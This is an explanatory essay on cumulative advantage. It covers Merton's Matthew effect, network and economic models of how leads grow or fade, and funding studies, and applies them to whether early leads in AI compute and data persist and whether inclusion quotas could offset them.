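# Cumulative advantage in AI: whether early leads in compute and data last, and whether inclusion quotas can offset them

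## What did Merton claim, and what would it mean to offset it?

Cumulative advantage is a process in which having more of a resource now raises the amount gained later. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1910–2003) made the idea well known through his work on science. A recognised researcher gets better facilities, does more noticeable work with them, and so earns more recognition. Small early differences can grow large this way, even between people of similar ability. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) may face a similar process, since a successful model brings in money that buys computing power for the next one. If so, the early leaders could become very hard to catch. One possible response is a quota that brings underrepresented groups into the field. Whether a quota could help depends on what compounds, and Merton used one name for two different things.

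### The 1968 paper

The name "Matthew effect" comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that those who have will receive more and those who don't will lose even what they have. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton applied it to the way scientists give each other credit. His main evidence was interviews with American Nobel laureates that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted for her doctoral dissertation. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work.

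Most of the laureates' stories concerned joint papers and simultaneous discoveries. These cases are useful because two people of unequal fame have done roughly the same work, so a gap in credit is hard to attribute to quality. A laureate in chemistry said that readers who saw his name on a paper tended to forget the other names. A laureate in medicine said that when a junior co-author looks for a job, the people hiring wonder how much of the work was the candidate's. Juniors who went on to do good work of their own usually got proper credit in the end. Simultaneous discovery could be harsher. One laureate remembered a man who had the idea for an experiment but found nobody willing to run it, and who became "a footnote" when others later ran it and won the Nobel Prize.

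The laureates tried to correct the bias themselves. Zuckerman found that they increasingly let collaborators' names go first on joint papers, especially after winning the prize. Merton doubted that this did much good, and one laureate explained that people would credit him with the whole thing even if his name came last. This small attempt to offset the Matthew effect changed the order of the names but not how readers assigned credit.

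The interviews come from people who gained by the bias, which makes them more believable than complaints from people who lost by it, but they don't show how large it was. Merton also cited a survey of physicists in which, on average, 85 percent said they knew a given Nobel laureate's work and 17 percent said they knew that of a physicist without awards, but the laureates may simply have done better physics. As a proper test, he proposed comparing how quickly and widely others cite near-identical discoveries by scientists of unequal rank. As far as he knew, nobody had run this test, but later researchers took up the measurement.

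He also described a kind of exclusion that needs no bias. The French Academy has forty seats, so somebody of equal merit must always be left outside, in an imaginary "forty-first chair". Descartes, Molière and Rousseau were all left out. Judges do make mistakes, but Merton attributed most of the exclusion to the fixed number of seats. A quota within a body of forty can therefore change who is excluded, but somebody of equal merit will still be left out.

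Near the end of the paper, Merton extended his theory about reputation to institutions and called the wider principle cumulative advantage. Universities with a record of success get far more research money and then attract the best students, so the rich get richer "at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". The poorer universities could still be growing, but more slowly than the rich ones. Six universities had awarded 22 percent of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but had trained 69 percent of the PhDs who later won Nobel Prizes. The twelve leading universities kept 70 percent of the future laureates they had trained, compared with 28 percent of their other PhDs. These figures show that money and talent gather in the same places. They don't show how much of the success the money caused, since a good university may also be good at spotting talent early.

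### What the 1988 sequel added

Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton defined cumulative advantage more fully. Initial advantages in training, position and resources bring further advantages, so that gaps between scientists, or between institutions, widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". Without such processes, Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller University, with their enormous resources and prestige, would be expected to have gathered nearly all American laureates within five years of the prize. Together they had gathered only about a third.

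Merton offered three reasons why cumulative advantage might not grow indefinitely, and called them speculation. First, too much talent can gather in one place. Gifted young researchers don't want to be overshadowed by senior colleagues, and some senior researchers don't want gifted young rivals nearby. Second, less wealthy universities can concentrate their money in a few departments and compete for first-rate people there. Third, governments may deliberately spread funds more widely because voters dislike seeing a few great centres take so much. He expected leading departments to decline eventually while others rose.

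The funding figures in his two papers fit this picture better than they fit a runaway process. According to the 1968 paper, ten institutions received 38 percent of federal support in 1962. According to the 1988 paper, ten universities received 28 percent of federal money for academic research and development in 1981. The two totals may not cover the same spending, so the drop is only weak evidence that funding became less concentrated.

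The weakness of the 1988 version is that it can fit almost any outcome, since a gap that widens counts as cumulative advantage and one that stops widening counts as evidence of a countervailing process. Merton predicted a tendency but gave no rates or thresholds, and he said that nobody had systematically studied the countervailing forces in science. It is therefore risky to apply his conclusion to another field only because that field resembles science.

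Merton makes another argument in the sequel that bears directly on quotas. American schools reward children who are clever for their age, which favours early developers over late ones. Late developers from well-off families usually reach college anyway and have time to improve, while poor ones don't get scholarships and drop out. The same rule applies to everyone, yet it shuts out poor children more than well-off ones without anybody intending it. Merton had no figures for how many people science loses this way, and they would have been hard to get because those people never appear in its records.

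### Credit and resources

Credit is other people's judgment of existing work, while resources determine what work a person or an organisation can do. In science the two are closely linked, and Merton even said that income, promotion and access to equipment all derive from recognition by peers. But unequal credit and unequal resources call for different remedies. Merton's 1968 paper describes a committee that rejected a manuscript missing Lord Rayleigh's name, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Hiding every author's name would help with that sort of bias, but it would do nothing for a laboratory that can't afford equipment.

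Some cases from the history of women in science separate the two quite clearly. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, the historian Margaret Rossiter (1993) argued that sociologists had focused on the over-recognition of the famous and neglected the people who lose credit, many of them women. She named this the Matilda effect, after the American suffragist Matilda Joslyn Gage. One of her examples, the physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer, was officially an unpaid "volunteer" at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s because of its rules against employing relatives. But she belonged to Enrico Fermi's research group, so she had the working environment without the post, and she later shared a Nobel Prize. Lise Meitner had something closer to the reverse. The Nobel committee gave the prize for nuclear fission to her collaborator Otto Hahn alone, while an American women's press club made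 her "woman of the year". Rossiter called such honours compensatory recognition, and didn't think Meitner would have considered hers close to a major scientific award.

Rossiter also criticised Merton for describing the Matthew effect as useful rather than deploring it. This is a little harsh, because although he argued that a famous name helps scientists find important papers among thousands, he also said that the effect damages young researchers' careers. Her other point is difficult to answer, because Zuckerman had done most of the work behind the 1968 paper, and Merton later admitted that it should have carried both their names.

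Among AI developers, resources probably matter more than credit, though a famous company may find it easier to raise money and recruit. A chip performs the same calculations whoever owns it, and an hour spent on one company's model is unavailable to everyone else. Merton noted that using published knowledge doesn't use it up, and that scientists win recognition by giving their findings away. AI developers, however, have incentives to keep important information proprietary, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists among the obstacles to managing AI's risks. The same incentives presumably slow rivals, so open publication does less to help followers catch up in commercial AI than in science.

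### What an AI model is made from

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large network of numerical settings that a computer adjusts by working through examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images or other data, then train the model on it for weeks or months using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage of training, which takes less computing power but a lot of skilled labour, makes the model better at particular tasks. After release, developers often use feedback from the public to improve it further. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers need computing power ("compute"), data and skilled people, and they have very unequal access to all three.

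Compute is the easiest to count. The research group Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, while SpaceXAI, which used the least of the five large American developers covered, was using about 615,000. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at that time. A review of the field, *LLM Harms* (2025), puts Africa's share below 1 percent.

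Access to data is unequal too, even though so much text is on the open internet. Most of the world's languages have little text there, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and a company with hundreds of millions of users collects feedback that a newcomer can't get. Skilled people go where the pay and equipment are good. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the United States as the main hub for elite researchers, and organisations in poorer countries as struggling to keep the people they have.

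*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) uses Merton's term for a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute. Revenue plays the role here that recognition plays in science. The paper's passage describes this loop but doesn't measure it. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, works against the loop because it can be a cheap way to gain much of the stronger model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that distillation can't by itself push the frontier forward, since it needs a stronger model to learn from. It therefore helps followers catch up more than it helps them take the lead.

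### Quotas, set-asides and three meanings of "offset"

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), Merton touched on the politics of cumulative advantage long before he named the Matthew effect. He held that science should be open to anyone with the talent for it, because excluding capable people also holds back knowledge. He expected democracies to respond with more regulation when advantages accumulate for some parts of the population without a matching difference in ability, but he didn't say whether that regulation should allocate places or resources.

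An inclusion quota reserves a share of jobs, seats or memberships for an underrepresented group but transfers no resources. For example, a rule might require that women hold 40 percent of the research posts at an AI company. A resource set-aside reserves a share of the resource itself, as when a public computing centre keeps a tenth of its hours for universities in poorer regions. The two can overlap, because a job at a well-equipped company usually comes with some use of its machines, but the company decides what they are used for and employees lose that access when they leave. *LLM Harms* reports proposals for "compute quotas" that would curb monopolistic control. These aren't inclusion quotas, because they concern who holds the compute and don't reserve places. The review itself concludes that without deliberate redistribution of compute and governance rights, advanced AI will entrench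 existing inequalities.

People who want to "offset" cumulative advantage may mean different things by it. An economist or a competition regulator will probably want less concentration, meaning that the leading firms' share of compute, data or talent falls, or at least stops rising. Someone concerned with representation will want a group to hold more of the positions at the frontier, such as research and executive posts at the leading developers. A third aim is for the group to have more say in decisions about AI and a larger share of its benefits, whoever employs its members.

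Progress on one of these needn't bring progress on the others. If the largest AI company filled half its research posts with people from underrepresented groups, representation would improve a great deal, but the company would be as dominant as before. It might even become more dominant if it hired those people away from smaller rivals. If a regulator then split the company into four equal parts, each with the same mix of staff, concentration would fall without changing representation.

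Concentration can rise even while the leaders change. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used employment records to trace AI workers moving between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of firms took in 55.8 percent of these workers in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. Yet in the United States about 27 percent of the firms at the core of the network dropped out of it in an average year, compared with fewer than 10 percent in the network for other workers. With that much turnover, the leaders were not entrenched, if entrenchment means having a lead that lasts because it creates further advantages. But turnover does little for a group that is missing from both the old leaders and the new ones.

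People can also benefit from AI without having much say in decisions about it. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses hosted access, where people use a model over the internet while it runs on the provider's machines. Users don't have to pay for the infrastructure themselves, and this may be the quickest way to spread the benefits of AI to people who could never build a leading model. But they may be unable to adapt the model to their own data and may have little control over when the provider changes it.

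## When does an early lead grow, and when does it fade?

People use "the rich get richer" to describe several processes with different outcomes. A leader may pull away from everyone else, keep the same proportional lead for decades, or see that lead slowly shrink even as it keeps growing. The outcome depends mainly on how much extra growth each additional unit of the resource brings, but copying by rivals, ageing equipment and outside money can change it.

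### Compounding and repeated penalties

In a 2006 review, the sociologists Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich found that their colleagues meant different things by "cumulative advantage". Kurlychek and Johnson (2019), in *Cumulative Disadvantage in the American Criminal Justice System*, explain the main distinction with credit cards. Interest on an unpaid balance makes a debt grow faster the larger it is, which is compounding in Merton's sense, applied to disadvantage. But people can also fall further into debt because they owe money on several cards, or because a poor credit score raises the interest they pay. In this second sense, a lasting characteristic, such as race or class, harms people repeatedly, in schooling, work and health.

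A gap can widen through compounding or through a repeated penalty, but the remedies differ. A transfer large enough to bring the poorer person level would end the gap if compounding is the only cause, but the gap would reopen if the cause is a repeated penalty. For example, if a government stops a company from buying the best AI chips, the company faces that penalty every year, whatever its size, and a single gift of chips wouldn't remove it.

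Compounding and repeated penalties can also combine. *Unequal Pathways through American Universities* (Pfeffer and Goldrick-Rab, 2011) followed 4,716 students who had started at four-year colleges. Students' later progress depended strongly on whether they had kept up earlier, and falling behind harmed those from poorer families more. DiPrete and Eirich call this "path- and status-dependent" cumulative advantage. The study accounted for grades and earlier achievement, but the students who fell behind may have differed in ways that the data missed. Pfeffer and Goldrick-Rab partly blame rigid rules, since students who take time off often have to start again.

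### The gap and the ratio

In *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, the sociologist Daniel Rigney separates absolute Matthew effects, in which the rich gain while the poor lose, from relative ones, in which both gain but the rich gain more. He imagines two bank accounts of $1,000 and $100 that each earn 10 percent a year. After ten years they hold $2,594 and $259. The gap has grown from $900 to $2,335, though the larger account is still ten times the smaller one. Rigney counts the wider gap as a Matthew effect because dollars are what people spend.

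That is reasonable for household wealth, but the ratio may matter more between AI developers. AI models tend to improve by roughly similar steps each time developers multiply training compute by the same factor. If so, a company that stays at twice its rival's compute keeps about the same technical advantage as both grow, even though the gap in chips widens.

A simple equation shows how the gap and the ratio can move differently:

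dx/dt = a·x^p

Here x is the amount of the resource, t is time, a sets the overall speed of growth, and the exponent p determines how growth depends on size. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (Perc, 2014) uses an equation of the same form to review measurements from many fields. Suppose a leader starts with 2 units and a follower with 1, and they differ in nothing else.

With p = 1, growth is proportional to size. If the leader starts with 2 units, the follower starts with 1, and both grow by 50 percent a year, the leader has 15.2 units after five years and the follower has 7.6. The gap has grown from 1 unit to 7.6, but the ratio is still 2.

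With p = 0.5, doubling the resource raises growth by only about 41 percent. If a is 1, the leader has 41.1 units at t = 10 and the follower has 36, so the ratio has fallen to 1.14, but the gap has widened from 1 to 5.1. Measuring only the gap would therefore miss that the follower has nearly caught up in proportion.

With p = 2, doubling the resource quadruples its growth rate. If a is 0.1, the leader has 10 units at t = 4 and the follower has 1.67, a ratio of 6. At t = 5, the leader's amount becomes infinite under the equation, while the follower has 2 units.

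| Case | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| p = 0.5, a = 1 | 10 | 41.1 | 36 | 1.14 | 5.1 |
| p = 1, 50% a year | 5 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 2 | 7.6 |
| p = 2, a = 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 8.3 |

A lead can also come purely from having had more time. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* lists length of exposure to good conditions as one of the mechanisms that can drive inequality. If everyone gains the same amount each year (p = 0), someone who started early stays ahead by a fixed amount, which matters less as everyone's total grows.

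Proportional growth, which keeps the leader's relative advantage constant, is easy to confuse with runaway growth, which increases it. Perc illustrates growth "proportional with the size" with circles of diameter 5, 4 and 3, which become 25, 16 and 9 and then 625, 256 and 81. Each step squares the diameter, so the largest circle goes from 1.7 times the diameter of the smallest to 7.7 times. The drawing therefore shows runaway growth, although its label describes proportional growth.

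Real growth also has limits. Bask and Bask quote Merton's 1988 remark that "the extrapolation of local exponentials is notoriously misleading", and they point out that small differences can grow even where nobody can become infinitely rich. They propose to detect the Matthew effect by testing whether the paths from two nearly identical starting points diverge at an exponential rate. This would show that a process magnifies small differences. But entrenchment depends on the same person staying ahead, which the test wouldn't establish, because in a process with limits the two paths can diverge and later change places.

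### Why early arrivals stay on top

Network models treat the same problem in more detail, with links as the resource. *Cooperative behaviour in complex systems* (2009) credits an influential early model to Derek de Solla Price, who counted citations between scientific papers in 1965. Price built on the economist Herbert Simon's theory that the rich get richer, and assumed that a paper with many citations is more likely to receive the next one. He called this cumulative advantage.

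The best-known model is the one that the physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, published in 1999. They add one member at a time to a growing network, and each newcomer makes m links to existing members. The chance that a newcomer picks a particular member is that member's number of links, k, divided by the total for everybody. This rule is "preferential attachment". Every link has two ends, so after t steps there are about 2mt ends to share out, and a member with k links gains new ones at the rate

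dk/dt = m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t)

A member that joined at step t₀ should have k = m·(t/t₀)^0.5 links at step t, where m is the number of links each new member starts with. Barabási and Albert compared members who joined at steps 5 and 95. By this formula, the older one should have about 4.4 times as many links as the younger, however long the network grows, even though they differ only in when they joined.

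This is the p = 1 case again, except that growth slows as more members compete for each new link. The first arrival keeps its rank, but its share of all link ends falls from about 5 percent after 100 steps to 0.5 percent after 10,000. Early arrivals can therefore stay ahead of later ones without dominating the network.

Barabási and Albert also removed each part of the model in turn. When newcomers chose partners at random, very popular members practically disappeared. When the preference for popular members remained but nobody new could join, everyone eventually became linked to everyone else. So lasting inequality in this model needs both a steady supply of newcomers and a preference for popular members.

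### How a latecomer can overtake

In the basic model, no member is inherently better than another at attracting links. *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks* (Bianconi and Barabási) adds this difference by giving each member a fixed "fitness" η, its ability to attract links. A newcomer now chooses a member with a probability proportional to η times k, the member's current number of links. Each member's number of links still grows as a power of time, but the exponent is η/C instead of 0.5, where C depends on how fitness varies across the network. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is about 1.255.

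Under the formula, if a member with fitness 0.3 joins at step 1 and one with fitness 0.9 joins at step 100, the latecomer catches up at about step 1,000. If the early member's fitness is 0.6, the latecomer doesn't catch up until about step 1,000,000. A latecomer with a moderate fitness advantage could therefore spend most of a network's history behind.

Fitness explains how latecomers can overtake early leaders, which pure preferential attachment can't. *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017) notes that some late-coming authors collect more citations than the first movers in their field, and attributes this to the quality of their work. But *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) defines fitness as a member's propensity to attract links, so a researcher who estimates it from the links a member attracted has only redescribed that member's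 success. To explain the success, the researcher would need to measure quality in some other way beforehand.

The model also keeps fitness constant, although Bianconi and Barabási acknowledge that it changes in some real systems. This limitation is important for AI developers because a newcomer with a better method may overtake the leader only if it can keep the method to itself for long enough.

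### When one actor takes nearly everything

Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, replaced k in the attachment rule with a power of k, much as p changes the growth equation. Below an exponent of 1, popular members still do better, but members with very many links become rare. Above 1, a single member ends up with links to nearly all the others. Above 2, there is some chance that every newcomer links to the first member. By their formula, this chance is about 27 percent for an exponent of 3.

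The exponent can be hard to infer from the final result. In Krapivsky and colleagues' data on 783,339 papers, the most cited paper had 8,904 citations. An exponent of about 0.86 fits that maximum, but so does a version of the model in which highly cited papers gain citations in proportion to the number they already have. A snapshot of who has how much is therefore weak evidence about how the leaders got there. Perc similarly argues that many processes can produce the same very unequal distribution and that a proper test has to follow growth over time.

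A winner-takes-all process may take a very long time to produce a winner, so the lack of a winner so far doesn't rule out such a process. Krapivsky and Krioukov (2008), in *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment*, found that networks with an attachment exponent above 1 can stay far from their final state even after growing very large. They could reproduce the structure of a real network such as the internet with a process that would eventually leave almost every node with few links.

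A member that is fit enough can also take a large share when the exponent is exactly 1. Bianconi and Barabási's *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks* describes first-mover advantage, "fit-get-rich" and winner-takes-all as distinct phases of the same model, depending on how fitness varies. A dominant company might therefore owe its position to its size or to being unusually good. In the second case, a better rival would have some chance of displacing it.

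### Increasing returns and lock-in

Economists have studied these questions in markets, where people choose products and firms can respond. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models two technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them. Two types of customers, with different tastes, arrive one at a time in random order.

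Suppose one type of customer values technology A at 10 and B at 6, and the other type values A at 6 and B at 10. Each adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for later customers. At first, everyone follows their own taste. But if enough customers who like A happen to arrive to put it 5 adopters ahead, customers who prefer B will choose A too. From then on everyone picks A, so its lead keeps growing. Arthur showed that with increasing returns, one technology is bound to take over, but nobody can know in advance which one. It might be the one that would have served people less well in the long run. If adoption added nothing to a technology's value, customers would keep following their own tastes and neither technology would take over.

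Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that Arthur's model proves less about real markets than it seems to. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) examined the most famous supposed case of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, and argued that the evidence for the superiority of its rival, the Dvorak layout, was poor. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) separated three cases. An early choice may have lasting effects that do no harm, it may turn out badly even though people chose sensibly given what they knew, or it may be a mistake that people could have avoided at the time. Only the third would show that the market had failed. Liebowitz and Margolis thought it rare, because the owner of a better technology can profit by helping people switch. In Arthur's basic model nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can cut prices or lend money to win early customers.

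Their reply is strong on whether the winning product is bad, but weaker on whether it is hard to displace. The owner of a good product can still be entrenched. For AI, the second question matters more, because the concern is about who controls the resources as well as whether the models are good.

A current leader may also owe little to having been first. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* uses "path dependence" only for processes in which early conditions keep mattering, not for those in which only recent history matters. If last year's success brings in customers this year, but success five years ago no longer has any effect, a leader can have a real advantage and still lose it after one or two bad years.

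### Learning from experience

Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing became the classic description of the learning curve, in which producers get better with practice and their costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time their total past output doubles. If that percentage is 20, a company that has produced twice as much as its rival has costs 20 percent lower. The advantage lasts as long as the ratio between their total outputs does. If the ratio falls to 1.14, as in the p = 0.5 example, the cost advantage shrinks to about 4 percent.

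Some of this learning spreads to other companies. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that makers of memory chips learned about three times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit of another firm's. A small producer can still learn a lot from other firms, because together they make many more chips than it does. Irwin and Klenow also found that little of the learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next, so leaders had to rebuild most of the advantage they had gained from experience.

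### Will the leader defend its position or sit on it?

The network models leave out strategy. A real leader can spend money to keep rivals out, and Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) why it may outbid them. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and if a rival patents a competing product, each will earn 35. The patent is worth 35 a year to the rival but 65 to the monopolist, which would lose that much if the rival entered. The monopolist may therefore buy the patent and never use it. The same reasoning could apply to scarce chips or researchers, if a rival can't enter without them. Buying up what rivals need works less well where there are many ways to enter, because the leader would have to pay to block each one.

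Kenneth Arrow had described the opposite incentive in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). If a company already earns 60 from an old product and a new one would earn 100 in its place, the company gains only 40 by inventing it. A newcomer would gain the full 100. But Arrow's monopolist has no rival about to make the same invention, while in Gilbert and Newbery's model the monopolist knows that a rival will get the patent if it doesn't get there first.

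In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983), Jennifer Reinganum modeled an incumbent and a challenger competing to innovate when neither knows when its research will succeed. Spending more makes early success more likely. The incumbent keeps earning from its old product until somebody succeeds, so its own research may end those earnings sooner. The challenger has no such earnings to lose. If the invention is radical enough to take over the whole market, the incumbent therefore spends less than the challenger and is more likely to lose its position.

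Pre-emption is thus most plausible when the next step is predictable and requires a scarce input. Reluctance is more plausible when the next step is uncertain and would destroy the leader's present business. For example, a search company that earns its money from advertising might hesitate to release a chatbot that answers questions without showing adverts, while a start-up wouldn't. A leader whose new models replace its old ones at a higher price has much less reason to hold back.

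### Leapfrogging

In *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon described how success can make a leader slow to change. They wanted to explain why technological leadership had passed between countries, as when Britain overtook the Netherlands in the eighteenth century. The leading country usually keeps its lead because it has more experience. Occasionally, though, a new technology appears that is better in the long run but worse at first, because nobody has experience with it.

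Suppose experienced workers in the leading country make 10 units an hour with the old technology, and workers in the other country make 4. The new technology yields 6 at first and could eventually yield 20. The leading country would lose by switching, since its wages are based on 10 units an hour. The other country benefits immediately from switching, gains experience with the new method, and eventually goes ahead.

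This works only if experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one and the leader is unwilling to accept a temporary loss. In the model that unwillingness makes sense, because learning benefits the whole national industry and no single firm has a reason to pay for it. A large company could keep more of the benefit and might decide that the loss was worth it. The idea is also harder to apply to AI because a new way of training models might make much of the leader's know-how obsolete but still need just as many chips, leaving the leader with most of its advantage in compute.

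### Conditions to check

A company's proportional lead in compute grows only if returns are more than proportional over the whole feedback loop, from compute to customers to money for more compute. If doubling a company's compute raises the revenue it can spend on new compute by 60 percent, that revenue grows as compute to the power of about 0.68, and the leader's proportional advantage will shrink. The return over the whole loop may be weak even if one part of it is strong. Returns also differ between fields that look similar. In *Performance-related differences of bibliometric statistical properties of research groups*, citations rose more than proportionally with the number of publications among medical research groups, but not among the top fifth of chemistry groups.

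**Speed of diffusion.** Suppose again that both companies grow by 50 percent a year through their own efforts, and that copying also closes a tenth of the follower's proportional gap each year. After seven years the follower has grown from half the leader's size to about three-quarters, but the absolute gap has grown from 1 to about 8. The absolute gap would shrink only if copying closed more than a third of the proportional gap each year. Lags measured in time can also mislead. A follower that is always one year behind a leader growing by 50 percent a year has two-thirds of the leader's resources. If growth speeds up to 100 percent a year, the same one-year lag leaves it with half. This could matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research.

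**Depreciation.** Chips age and new models make old ones obsolete, so a leader has to keep replacing part of its lead. This helps the follower only if returns are diminishing. In the p = 0.5 example, losing 10 percent of the stock per unit of time makes both companies level off at 100 units. The gap between them peaks at about 2.4 units, then shrinks toward zero. With p = 1, the same percentage loss leaves the ratio at 2. With p = 2, depreciation can ruin the follower. At a loss rate of 15 percent, any company with less than 1.5 units shrinks, so the leader at 2 units grows while the follower at 1 declines. This is Rigney's absolute Matthew effect, caused here by depreciation at the same rate for both companies.

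**Outside finance.** The growth equation assumes that each company grows only from what it already has, but investors, governments and rich parent companies can add to that. If both companies grow by 50 percent a year and the follower also receives 0.5 units a year from outside, the gap stays at 1 unit. After five years the leader has 15.2 units and the follower has 14.2. If the outside money starts only after five years, when the gap is 7.6 units, the follower needs 3.8 units a year just to stop it from widening. But investors may prefer the company that is already ahead, in which case their money strengthens its advantage.

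## How strong is cumulative advantage when it is measured?

Scientists who win one grant are more likely to win another, but this doesn't show that the first grant helped them, because they may be better scientists. Suppose that 100 strong researchers each have a 30 percent chance of winning any competition, 100 ordinary ones each have a 10 percent chance, and winning doesn't change these chances. About 40 people will win the first competition, 30 of them strong. About 25 percent of these winners will win the second competition, compared with about 19 percent of those who lost the first. This gap looks like a Matthew effect, but it arises only because a larger share of the first winners are strong researchers.

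Adjusting for publications and citations only partly solves this problem, because these are rough measures of ability and a selection committee may notice promise that they don't yet reflect. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, add that a committee may choose the people whose work is improving fastest, and those people might have done just as well without the prize. More convincing studies use cases where luck decided who got an early advantage, or assign the advantage at random.

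### Just above and just below a funding line

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a €250,000 Dutch grant for people who have recently finished a PhD. Committees score the proposals and fund everyone above a cutoff. When two proposals are nearly equal, luck largely decides which one ends up above the cutoff, so the lowest-ranked winners and the highest-ranked losers should be about equally able. If their careers later diverge, the grant is the likely cause. Comparing people just above and just below a cutoff in this way is called a regression discontinuity design.

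Of the narrow winners, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. Not counting the first grant, the winners had received an average of €40,000 more than the losers after four years and about €180,000 more after eight, by which time their total was more than twice the losers'. In 2018, 28 percent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the losers. Neighbouring applicants elsewhere in the ranking showed no such difference, so small differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap at the funding cutoff.

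The money didn't seem to make the winners more productive, though. Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff. The earlier grant itself may have impressed later reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal. The funding gap grew because the winners won more often. Their later grants were no larger than the losers', and each programme capped what anyone could receive at one time.

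The narrow winners won the mid-career grant more often partly because they were more likely to apply. Fifty-nine percent of them did, compared with 40 percent of the narrow losers. This difference arose because more of the losers chose not to compete, not because more of them had left academia or moved abroad.

These figures allow an estimate of how much the missing applications mattered. About 44 percent of the winners who applied succeeded, compared with 25 percent of the losers who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10 percent, which would have closed about 30 percent of the gap. If the additional applicants had been as successful as the earlier winners, about half the gap would have closed. The estimate is crude, because people who choose to apply may differ from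 those who don't, but it suggests that a good deal of the Dutch gap has some cause other than dropping out.

### The same test with six funders

The Dutch result comes from a single funding scheme. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag et al., 2025) repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Luxembourg, Austria and the United Kingdom. Of the applicants who had won early-career funding, 26 percent later won a grant meant for more senior researchers, compared with 15 percent of those who had missed out.

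Near the funding line, the figures were 20 percent and 18 percent. The unrounded difference was about 3 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the gap between all winners and all losers, so most of that gap seems to reflect differences between the people. The evidence for the remaining effect is also fairly weak (p = 0.087). Here p is the estimated probability that the true difference isn't positive, so the odds are about ten to one that early funding helped at all.

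The comparison was also less reliable than the Dutch one, because most of the six funders have no strict cut-off and their panels discuss the scores before deciding. Traag and colleagues had to estimate where the cut-off would have been, and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. A panel might have noticed something about the funded applicants that the scores didn't reflect. This is less worrying because the two groups were nearly identical in age, year of PhD, and earlier publications and citations.

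The combined figure also averages over large differences between funders. In Luxembourg, 46 percent of narrow winners and 14 percent of narrow losers later won a senior grant. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, narrow losers did better, at 50 percent against 38 percent for narrow winners, though with so few people near the line this could be chance. Traag and colleagues suggest that Luxembourg may have widened its gap by encouraging grantees to apply again. The Canadian institutes, by contrast, offer bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who miss out. If these explanations are right, the strength of the Matthew effect depends a lot on rules that funders can change.

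### Do reviewers favour earlier winners?

Comparing applicants near the line reveals little about those far from it, so Traag and colleagues also built a statistical model of everyone who applied. They assumed that an applicant's quality can't be observed directly but affects both review scores and citations. They used those scores and citations to estimate each applicant's quality, then estimated how two applicants of similar quality differ afterwards when only one got funding. Early funding could make people apply again sooner or make reviewers score their next proposal more highly.

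Earlier funding had a clear effect only on later applications. An applicant of average quality had a 36 percent chance of applying again within five years after a win, compared with 29 percent after a rejection. This result held under different assumptions about how closely scores and citations reflect quality, and for all but one of the funders that the team could analyse separately. Earlier funding didn't raise later review scores and may have lowered them slightly, but that result changed with the assumptions.

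Bol and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that reviewers also rated earlier winners more highly. They inferred this from the winners' better success rate, without modelling the scores of later proposals. The larger study is probably the better guide to what usually happens, but it doesn't rule out reviewer bias in the Dutch programme.

It also doesn't show that reviewers are unbiased in general. If reviewers marked women down by the same amount in every competition, part of that penalty would be counted as lower quality, because the model estimates quality partly from the reviewers' own scores. The model can detect whether an earlier win changes later scores, but it could easily miss a bias that was there from the start. Such a bias would repeat rather than compound, and encouraging women to apply again wouldn't remove it.

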